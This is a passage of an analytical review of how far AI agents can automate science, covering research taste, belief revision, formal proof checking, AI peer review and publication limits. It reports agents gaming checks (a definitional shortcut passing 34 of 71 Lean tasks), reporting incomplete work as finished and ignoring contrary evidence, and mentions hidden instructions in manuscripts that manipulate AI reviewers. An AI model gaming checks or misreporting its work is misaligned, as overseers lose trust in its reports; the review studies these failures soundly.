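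It is harder to stop agents from accepting weak checks, as they did in most of the logs Lee and colleagues read. A program can confirm that an agent tested a method on three materials, but someone has to judge whether three are enough to support the claim. GPT-6 Astra's papers matched their records but still failed to meet all the scientists' conditions, so accurate reporting can improve without making the research good enough.

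## Which obstacles may need new methods, and which will no method remove?

Research agents may need new methods to choose important questions, revise their beliefs, retain what they learn from their projects and form new concepts. Belief revision now looks mostly like an engineering problem, while the other three are still open. Some limits will remain however good AI becomes. For example, a five-year trial needs five years of follow-up.

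### Choosing questions that matter

Research taste, the ability to choose questions and experiments that turn out to matter, may need a new method because feedback on those choices is slow and incomplete. A proof checker can score an attempt in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, and nobody learns what the abandoned questions would have led to.

Models already do well when people choose the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine learning tasks, while a separate agent wrote the code. They compared each model with the best of at least two human experts per task:

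compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours on a GPU and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result.

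These tasks had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, let agents choose what to test. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, forecast the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all of them. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, so the agents had plenty of good ideas, but it is not clear that they could pick the best. The experiment an agent ranked highest matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it did better than the one the agent wrote down first. With only seven papers, the study could easily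 have missed a modest benefit from ranking, and the auditors' own judgement is open to question.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' research proposals with the papers that whole communities of human researchers published in 2026. The agents could search only literature from before that year. Their proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals shared research problems with the papers far more often than they shared approaches.

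This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human researchers could read one another's 2026 papers as they appeared. Matching is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. The ratings are more informative. The reviewers, who were not told which documents came from AI, gave the proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71. But they identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. Also, none of the six models was a current flagship.

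#### Can developers train taste?

The best argument that taste is an engineering problem is that people have left a large record of what they valued. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper in each pair. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 83%, and was also 83% on papers from 2025, which were published after the training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the original test without this training, so general progress in AI seems to help too.

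Preferences that scientists state directly can also serve as training data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a model that learned from scientists' ratings of research ideas. In 69% of pairs of biology ideas, the model identified the one a scientist had rated as more novel, while the best existing models of this kind did no better than chance. In machine learning, *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports that when a model chose which candidate programs to run, agents needed about 15 hours to match what unguided agents achieved in 24.

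A model can predict citations well without recognising good questions, because it can favour popular topics. It may then reject an idea that researchers in the field do not yet value. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports that a small trained model's proposals won 25 comparisons with proposals derived from human papers, lost 25 and tied 10. But both proposals in each pair addressed the same research question, so the comparisons tested the plans and not the choice of question.

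A more decisive experiment would have agents and experienced researchers choose questions in the same field. One system would carry out all the projects, including those each side had rejected, and experts would judge the results without knowing who had chosen each question. If training on the outcomes made agents better at choosing questions in a new field, taste would be an engineering problem. If agents still could not beat the first idea they wrote down after many such rounds, it would seem more likely that a new method was needed. AI companies do not seem to trust agents to choose research questions yet. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four companies, which saw no sign that any of them left research priorities or spending decisions to agents.

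### Revising a belief against the evidence

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a result should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true / chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose an agent is 80% sure of a hypothesis, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then gets a result that is eight times as likely if the hypothesis is false. The new odds are 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, so the agent should be about 33% sure. An agent that records the result but carries on as before is treating it as uninformative.

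Agents may do this because training usually rewards a correct final answer, which a model can reach without testing its hypotheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists learn over years of practice to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. A model can work this out when prompted, but does not reliably do so otherwise.

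#### The study of reasoning traces

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of runs, a model labeled each step in the reasoning trace (the record of what the agent thought and did) as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and the researchers then looked at how the steps connected.

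| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence but does not use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a result contradicts it | 26% |
| The agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are less damning than they look. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of traces) in routine workflows, where they performed best, and least often (60%) in tasks that required them to form hypotheses. In a routine task, many results only confirm that a step worked. The percentages also lack a human baseline, and scientists' own notes might contain many untested hypotheses.

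Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds can't fix the problem, because the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they tested only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model called its tools. On CORE-Bench, a larger scaffold change nearly doubled one model's score. The three models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are also well behind current ones.

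Later evidence suggests that the weakness persists. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered the biological data behind benchmark questions. Shuffling and renaming the data rightly had almost no effect on the agents' answers. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents often noticed that the evidence was missing and gave the original answer anyway. Many also kept it when the data supported the opposite answer. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but most agents that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict.

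#### Why this may be only engineering

The altered-data test could also help fix the problem, because a program can change the data, check whether the agent's answer changes when it should, and use the result as a training score. Belief revision therefore passes the last of the five tests for an engineering obstacle, at least when someone knows what the data support.

Scaffolds can help by making agents state their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that requires agents to link every change of belief to specific evidence. Agents using the protocol stated beliefs and then updated them, which an agent that only planned its work never did. The protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but the agent can still misjudge the strength of the evidence it cites.

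More thinking time may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think much longer between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. Its computing efficiency rose by 38%, but the confidence interval includes zero improvement.

Newer models already differ in how strict they are about statistical uncertainty. In Kanke's experiments, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually allowed for it when setting the threshold for success, while the other four models rarely did. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, but it should be easy to teach models the experts' habit.

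A good test would be to train agents on altered data in several fields and then give them an open question in a different field. If they redesigned their study after a bad result, instead of adding caveats as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, engineering would have been enough. If they learned only to spot altered datasets, the problem would need new methods.

### Learning lastingly from one project to the next

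A doctoral student remembers which experiments failed and gradually gets better at planning new ones, but a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed once training ends. An agent can add text to its working context and leave notes for its successor, but the notes contain only what it chose to record. Developers could update the weights after every project, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier.

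*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that research can solve this. If he is right, notes alone may not be enough, because an agent also has to recognise when an old lesson applies to a new problem.

Direct evidence is scarce. Ríos-García and colleagues replayed parts of earlier successful runs to agents before a new attempt at the same task. One or two steps helped in routine workflows, but in tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. In one version of the test by Zhong and colleagues, agents could consult proposals from an earlier round. They drew on more varied literature, but their proposals were hardly any closer to the ideas people later published. However, nobody had told the agents which earlier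 proposals were good, so they had little to learn from.

Learning within a single project is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 43% of runs with Claude Fable 5.1 still improved their result after 30 of the 40 available GPU hours, compared with 21% of runs with the older GPT-5.

The argument for treating learning as an engineering problem is that agents don't need to learn as people do. Agents in the Purdue experiment built up papers and programs over several weeks by reading files that earlier agents had left. Companies also release new models every few months and can train them on records of past projects, so a lesson can reach the next model even if the current one can't learn it.

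To test whether this is enough, researchers could give ten related projects in a row to an agent that keeps notes, an agent whose weights are updated and an agent that starts afresh each time, then compare their results on the tenth. If the agent with notes kept improving at about the rate of a human researcher, lasting learning would be an engineering problem. If it soon stopped improving, and the agent with updated weights forgot other skills, developers would need a better way to update weights.

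### Forming new concepts

The objection that language models only recombine known ideas has a plausible basis in how they are trained. Existing text gives a model many examples of how to use known concepts, but none of a concept that nobody has written about. Reinforcement learning can reward an unfamiliar idea only if the model produces it in some attempt and the score reflects its value.

The critic of Lifland's forecast gave AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human Go players, as an example of foundational research. Inventing the approach behind AlphaGo seems different in kind from implementing and debugging an existing plan. If automating ingenuity takes ingenuity, AI could become very good at engineering and still be unable to invent such approaches.

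One reply was that earlier game-playing programs had already used AlphaGo's main ingredients: self-play, tree search and a type of neural network suited to images. Its builders found that combining them worked astonishingly well. The critic then accepted that research lies on a spectrum from routine work to insight. This weakens the claim that the two differ in kind, but AI could still become less useful towards the insight end.

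Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invention directly by having a model search the literature and sort 540 of the AI submissions into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of published parts, changes to the structure of a part, and parts that did not exist in the literature. None fell into the last class. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed experiments, also found no new parts.

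The human results weaken this evidence for the objection. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were combinations, 8% changed a part and none invented one. The tasks gave people little need or time to invent anything, so they can't show whether AI is worse at it. They show that an agent can overtake experts on some research tasks without inventing a new component. Submissions that changed the structure of a part were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that AI is moving along the spectrum.

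Mathematics may provide a better test. The August result on the zeta function combined published techniques. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain a new concept, but mathematicians have not finished explaining it. The best evidence would be a definition or construction from an AI proof that other researchers use to solve different problems.

Another test would be to train a model only on texts from before a known conceptual advance and see whether it makes the advance. For belief propagation, the texts would have to stop before 1962. If the model succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the objection. A failure would be weaker evidence for it, because the model would have far less text to learn from than current models do.

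### What LeCun and Marcus claim

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed systems that learn a model of the world, use it to predict the consequences of possible actions, and plan at several levels of detail. He has also argued in talks that language models are more likely to go wrong as their answers get longer, because small chances of error compound. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time, and an answer of a million tokens almost never does.

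The zeta result is strong evidence against the argument about drift, that errors accumulate as a model's output gets longer. Claude produced about 31 million tokens and still reached a correct proof, because its subagents could find errors and discard failed ideas. But the proof has little bearing on LeCun's claim about the physical world, since a mathematician doesn't have to predict what happens when someone heats a powder or moves a cell culture. Whether AI can reliably plan unfamiliar laboratory work would be a better test of that claim.

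Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. He wants to combine them with symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and logic. The recent proofs partly support him, because the proof assistant Lean is a symbolic system and gave people good reason to trust the proofs. But language models found much of the mathematics, and connecting them to an existing proof assistant was an engineering problem. Marcus's complaint about reliability is stronger in fields without such a checker, where agents still report incomplete work as finished.

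### Limits that no method removes

Four kinds of hard limit matter most for research.

Some research can't go faster than the process it studies. A cell takes time to divide, and a tree takes years to mature. AI may help people find a faster process, but then they are studying something different. Anyone who wants to know how a treatment affects patients after five years has to observe patients five years after treatment.

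Random variation limits how accurately any method can predict the result of a single experiment. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of chance by repeating 24 machine learning experiments nine times each. Even a forecaster who knew every experiment's average result would have had an error of about 0.21 when predicting single runs, compared with 0.61 for simply repeating the previous score. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors.

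A better model can't remove the limits set by scarce instruments. AI can choose better targets for a telescope, but it can't increase the number of clear nights in a year. People could build a second telescope, but that takes money and construction.

If nobody recorded what a patient ate in 1950, and no physical trace survives, an agent can only estimate it from other people's diets. The right answer may be that we can't know. In the altered-data test, agents often failed to say so when the evidence was gone.

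#### A five-year trial without desk work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a heart drug reduces deaths over five years. The durations below are illustrative, and in the last column, AI is assumed to do all the design, analysis and writing instantly.

| Stage | Months today | Months with instant desk work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | 0 |
| Approval and preparing hospitals | 6 | 6 |
| Recruitment | 18 | 18 |
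| Follow-up of the last patient | 60 | 60 |
| Analysis | 6 | 0 |
| Writing | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 102 | 84 |

The trial now takes seven years instead of eight and a half, a speed-up of 1.2. If AI also found suitable patients twice as fast, the trial would take six and a quarter years. Even with instant approval and recruitment, it would take five years, a speed-up of 1.7.

Noise determines how many patients the trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is approximately

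n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. If the drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, each group needs about 3,200 patients. If it cuts them only to 9%, each group needs about 13,500. An AI that predicted some of the variation between patients could reduce these numbers, but not the part that is due to chance.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring something other than survival, such as a blood marker after one year. But they would first need evidence from longer trials that changes in the marker predict changes in survival. AI can do more to increase the number of useful trials than to shorten each one. If it chose better drugs, fewer trials would fail, and hospitals could run several at once. Medicine would then produce more results each year, even though each trial took nearly as long as before.

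### Does human effort grow with the new part of a task?

Liang argues that even much better agents will leave people with work in proportion to the new part of a task. The model treats a task as E decisions. A share ν of them is new, which means that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People also have to check the output, correct errors and divide up the work, at costs of c_v, c_c and c_d per decision. Total human effort is then

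H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are new and a task of 1,000 decisions takes about 840 units of human effort. A better agent reduces this to 360. But if the task doubles in size, the effort doubles with either agent, to 1,680 or 720.

The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a fixed amount of instruction.
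2. A constant share of them is new and needs human input.
3. The effort of checking grows with the amount of output.
4. People know what they want and supply the goals.
5. The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang acknowledges that the first two assumptions build proportionality into the model. The simulations therefore can't test it. Most of the studies cited in support can't test it either, such as a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19%. That trial compared work with and without AI, whereas a test of the argument would measure how human effort changes as tasks get larger.

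The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which has a problem when applied to research. In the model, a decision is new if the agent doesn't know what the person wants, whereas a discovery is new if nobody knew the answer. One kind of newness can occur without the other. In the August work on the zeta function, Claude found a result that was new to mathematics but needed almost no information from Sumner beyond the goal. Liang accepts that human effort can stay constant when a goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result, but expects few goals to be like this.

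The Purdue experiment is a harder case for the model, because the agents had neither a precise goal nor an automatic score. Gusev and Bernal Neira could have let them run twice as long without writing more instructions, so the effort of instructing them did not have to grow with the amount of work. But if experts find that most of the output doesn't matter, the reason may be that people didn't make the decisions that would have made it useful.

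Liang considers the fifth assumption the most likely to fail. If an agent learned from each answer, so that the chance of needing help with decision t fell as 1/t, a person would have to make, on average, only about 7.5 of the first 1,000 decisions and 8.2 of the first 2,000. Solving lasting learning would therefore also remove much of the need for instruction.

The model also implies that extra agents can't speed up a chain of insights, because each insight depends on the one before. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run suggests that searching many directions at once can shorten the wait for the next insight, but the run is weak evidence while the origin of the key ideas is disputed.

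The third assumption holds best in fields without automatic checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the review of their agents' papers to take months, and it would take roughly twice as long if the agents had written twice as many.

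## Can the results be checked and published as fast as they are produced?

Agents can already write research faster than people can check it. Proof checkers and AI reviewers can do some of the checking, but a proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what its author intended, and two leading AI reviewers accept about half of the papers that conferences reject. Conferences and preprint servers have responded with limits on authors, which can hold back good results along with bad ones.

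### How large the backlog is

Gusev and Bernal Neira count 45 potential papers and eight proposed programmes of experiments from the Purdue agents. They assume that an expert needs three working days to check each one for correctness, novelty and usefulness. At that rate, one expert working full time would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check all 53 items, which the agents produced in a few weeks. If those few weeks were 20 working days, keeping up with the agents, which ran on one computer, would take eight full-time reviewers.

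The three-day figure is an assumption, and the researchers think it is more likely too low than too high. But reviewers may not need to check everything in full. Suppose an expert could discard four fifths of the items after an hour each, because they would not matter even if they were correct. Spending an hour on every item would take about seven working days, and fully checking the remaining 11 would take 33, so the total would fall from 160 days to 40. This would still take twice as long as the agents took, and it works only if the expert can quickly recognise which results matter.

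Unread work also breaks peer review's assumption that the author has already checked the paper. An author who spent months producing a result usually had to understand it. When an author submits an agent's work unread, the reviewers have to do the author's check as well as their own. Each paper needs two or three volunteer reviewers, and a careful review takes each of them several hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a machine can produce a conference submission for about two dollars.

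Conferences were already struggling with the volume of submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that submissions to the machine learning conference ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. At three reviews per paper and four hours per review, reviewing the 2026 submissions would take about 300,000 hours. AI is probably not the only cause of the increase, since interest in the field has also grown.

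### What a Lean proof establishes

If the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the proof can be wrong only if Lean itself is wrong. The part of Lean that checks proofs is kept small so that people can audit it. Proof assistants can verify proofs that human referees can't. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but couldn't certify it, and a proof assistant later did. Human readers also miss gaps in proofs. Physicists relied on the generalised quantum Stein's lemma for 13 years before anyone noticed a gap in its proof.

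The formal statement may still differ from the author's claim because a definition has an unexpected meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so the rule a − b + b = a fails whenever b is larger than a. The statement's conditions may also be impossible to meet. The statement "every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime" is true only because there are no such numbers.

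An agent that writes its own definitions can make a hard problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved for centuries, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an agent defines "prime" so that every positive number counts, it can prove this version in one line. In the research project described earlier, a shortcut in a definition let 34 of 71 tasks through.

Faulty statements are common even in tests that researchers rely on. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 warnings from automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems. For 398 of them, a program could confirm the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Not all of the other warnings are errors. The faults can raise or lower a model's reported score, because the model gets credit for trivial statements and loses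 it on false ones.

Checking that a statement matches the intended claim still takes much less work than checking the proof, especially when experts have already vetted the statement, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis. Newer areas have fewer ready-made statements, and mathematicians may have to examine a long chain of definitions before they can make the comparison.

Formal proof can also help in sciences that use mathematical reasoning. Researchers have used Lean to formalize theories of how gases bind to surfaces. This forces them to state every assumption, but only measurements can show whether a real gas satisfies those assumptions.

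### How well AI reviewers judge papers

Most papers contain claims that no proof checker can check, so researchers have tried using language models as reviewers. They usually test whether the model agrees with a conference's decisions. Balanced accuracy, one measure of this agreement, is the average of the share of accepted papers that the model would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject, so tossing a coin would score about 50%.

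Yamada and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer on ICLR papers. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have seen in training along with the decisions, and 66% on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. Their figure for human reviewers is also 66%, taken from the experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, although the AI and the human reviewers made different mistakes.

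| Reviewer | Accepts, of the papers accepted | Accepts, of the papers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, papers to 2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 76% | 52% | 62% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |

The figures for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer come from Zhang and colleagues, who read its reviews of 200 papers and judged whether each review amounted to an acceptance. The balanced accuracy in that row is calculated from their two percentages.

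The AI reviewers are lenient, which matters most when few submissions are good. Suppose agents submit 1,000 papers and 50 of them deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, The AI Scientist's reviewer would accept about 42 of the good papers and 494 of the others, so only 8% of the papers it accepted would be good. The human committee would accept about 24 good papers and 162 others, so 13% of its accepted papers would be good. Neither would be an adequate filter on its own, but the human committee would leave far fewer papers to check again.

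These tests measure agreement with conference decisions, not whether the papers are correct. An AI reviewer could match every decision and still miss fabricated data. ResearchArena's papers scored lower once reviewers could see the code and logs, so giving reviewers access to the evidence may matter more than making them better at judging prose.

Models also tend to favour their own output, and authors can manipulate them with instructions hidden in a manuscript. The organisers of ICML 2026 used hidden instructions to catch several hundred reviews by reviewers who had broken the rules by feeding papers to a language model.

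### Why nine AI judges can be worth two

A second AI reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If n reviewers are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With r = 0, nine reviewers give nine votes. With r = 1, they all make the same mistakes and give one. As an illustration, a panel of nine is worth exactly two votes if r is about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4375) = 2. At the same correlation, the five fresh agents that reviewed each stage of a Purdue paper would be worth about 1.8 votes.

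Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair of texts, and the majority's answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

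The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, adding more of them can't raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The choice of judges makes some difference. The correlation between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the most independent pair was worth 1.7 votes and the least independent 1.2. For this reason, Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's model check work produced with another's. However, these correlations come from judging short texts, which is very different from reviewing a paper, and the models were older than those used at Purdue. The correlation for research could be higher or lower, and someone would have to measure it.

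### Human reviewers miss most errors too

Human reviewers catch fewer errors than authors and readers often assume. In controlled trials in medicine, the earliest from 1998, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. Kim and colleagues cite a more recent experiment at a machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an inserted flaw. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify some of the flaws.

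If each reviewer finds 30% of the errors in a paper and they miss errors independently, three reviewers together find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle problems. Peer review is useful even though it misses errors, so it is unreasonable to demand that AI review be perfect before anyone uses it.

Human reviewers are still less likely than AI reviewers to make the same errors as an AI author, and they can lose their reputation if they approve bad work. AI reviewers can read far more and repeat calculations that a volunteer would never have time for. In a study of student projects that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, agents reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests assigning technical checks to AI reviewers and questions of interpretation and context to humans.

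Conferences have instead mostly set rules on whether reviewers may use AI. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the papers. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using it in ways the policy forbade. The experiment therefore compares two rules that many reviewers broke. It doesn't show what would happen if AI made the judgments, and neither rule makes reviewing fast enough to keep up with production.

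### What journals, conferences and preprint servers accept

Most venues don't ban AI-generated research outright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics don't allow AI tools to be listed as authors, and they require authors to disclose that they used them. A person has to take responsibility for the paper, so an honest author can publish only as much AI-generated work as they can check.

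Disclosure rules, such as ICLR's for 2027, depend on researchers' honesty, which can count against them. Crediting AI with all the work lowered a paper's ratings in the test by Leysen and colleagues, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing.

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, had one of the strictest rules on AI use. Authors could use AI in their research, but in the paper itself they could use it only for copy-editing or similar changes. The organisers argue that unchecked AI text shifts the work of verification from authors to reviewers. They report that they rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence of compliance for another 123 (12.7%). The evidence had to include a version history showing the paper before the AI edits, just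 after them and as submitted.

The organisers relied mainly on the detector Pangram but also considered other signs. They rejected 22 papers with lower scores because the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing. In a trial on passages from ten older papers, the detector flagged none of the permitted uses. Ten texts are too few to establish a low error rate, although the organisers cite audits that put false positives below 0.1%. Neither the detector nor the other signs measure the quality of the arguments, so the rule could exclude a good paper that an AI wrote.

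The preprint server arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool. According to ETV Bharat (2026), since May it has threatened to ban authors for a year if they leave clear evidence of unchecked AI text, such as made-up references or a chatbot's comments. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's paper only if a journal or conference has already accepted it.

On 1 October, arXiv also limited how often anyone may submit, to two submissions a month per author (Gooding, 2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the server received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that the September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. It calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gooding notes a debate over applying the limit to everyone.

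#### Raffel's three venues

The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel thinks the field needs new kinds of venue. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) suggests three, which he presents roughly in decreasing order of ridiculousness:

1. **A print-only journal.** Authors would submit handwritten papers, including the plots. Copying out an agent's work would be tedious enough to discourage people from submitting papers they don't care about.
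2. **A fully automatic journal.** AI would review every paper and decide within minutes, for a small fee that covers the cost and discourages floods of submissions. Acceptance would mean that a paper meets the most basic requirements.
3. **A retrospective conference.** Nobody could submit a paper. A committee would invite researchers whose work had proved influential over the past year or so.

The print-only journal would test effort instead of quality, and it would be useless for a proof with millions of lines of code. The automatic journal is the most practical way to deal with volume, but a reviewer as lenient as those in the table would let through about half of the papers below the bar. The journal would need access to code and logs to offer much assurance. The retrospective conference would have better evidence of importance than any reviewer has at submission, but someone has to read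 and use a paper before it can become influential, so the conference would reward good work without reducing the backlog.

### Publication rules can hide what agents can do

A limit on submissions can delay AI-generated research even if every paper is correct, and better models would not shorten the delay. At two papers a month, one person would need almost two years to post the 45 potential Purdue papers on arXiv, and the two researchers would need about 11 months if each submitted half.

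Gusev and Bernal Neira avoided the cap by putting all the output in a public repository, so the cap limits formal posting but not access. But a repository doesn't provide arXiv's moderation or a journal's review. Journals are slower still. A 2013 study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira found average delays of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication, depending on the field. Counts of published papers can therefore lag well behind what agents can produce.

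There is also no accepted way to publish a result that a machine has checked and agents have reviewed but no person has read. An author must either withhold it or let readers assume that a person checked it. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose publishing such results as separate claims, each labelled as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling or reviewed by a person. Readers could then decide how far to trust each claim. The labels would help only if someone verified them, and thousands of correct but useless claims could still make the valuable ones harder to find.

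### Is checking an engineering obstacle?

There is a good case that checking results is an engineering problem, because methods for improving it are known. Researchers can plant errors in papers, score a reviewer on how many it finds, and train models on that score. They can also give reviewers the code and logs, combine models whose errors differ, and translate more of a field's established results into Lean.

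Experts could judge whether such a system works by checking a random sample of the claims it accepts. Suppose agents accept 10,000 claims and experts check 100. If three are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so a sample of 100 would be nearly as informative if the agents had accepted 100,000 claims. Human effort could stay roughly constant as output grew, apart from a new audit whenever the models changed.

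One objection to relying on audits is that at a 3% error rate, about 300 of the 10,000 claims would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. This may be tolerable for small improvements to an algorithm, but not for the safety of a bridge. Reviewers trained on planted errors might also miss the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

Shared errors may be hard to fix through engineering. Kohli tried established ways of weighting the nine judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the right answers. Kohli also cites a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that when judges are no more capable than the model they evaluate, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. For the newest models, most of those answers would have to come from people or from machine checks.

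Whether the obstacle is an engineering problem or a fundamental one depends on the kind of checking. Checking that a proof is valid or that a calculation gives the stated number is mostly an engineering problem, because a program can score the answer. Judging whether a result matters may need a new method, because importance is as hard to score as the choice of a research question. Repeating a laboratory experiment takes as long as the original did, which puts a hard limit on how fast its results can be checked.

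A field can also require people to understand a result before anyone builds on it, for instance because the result could be dangerous. Human reading speed would then limit progress, however reliable AI review became. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that a field may have good reasons for such a rule, but want the field to state them openly and revisit the rule when they change.

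## What do forecasters expect, and how good have their forecasts been?

Amateur forecasters expect an AI-written paper in a leading journal by late 2027, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A large panel of experts expects slower change, but AI has already met or exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for 2026 and 2030. Some predictions by the leaders of AI companies have called for faster progress than occurred.

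### Papers with an AI as author

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. In June 2026, the 118 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* gave a 63% chance that this would happen at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before 2028. Kalshi's betting market on the same three conferences, *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), resolved as no. To resolve as yes, it required a published paper that listed an AI as an author, and preprints did not count.

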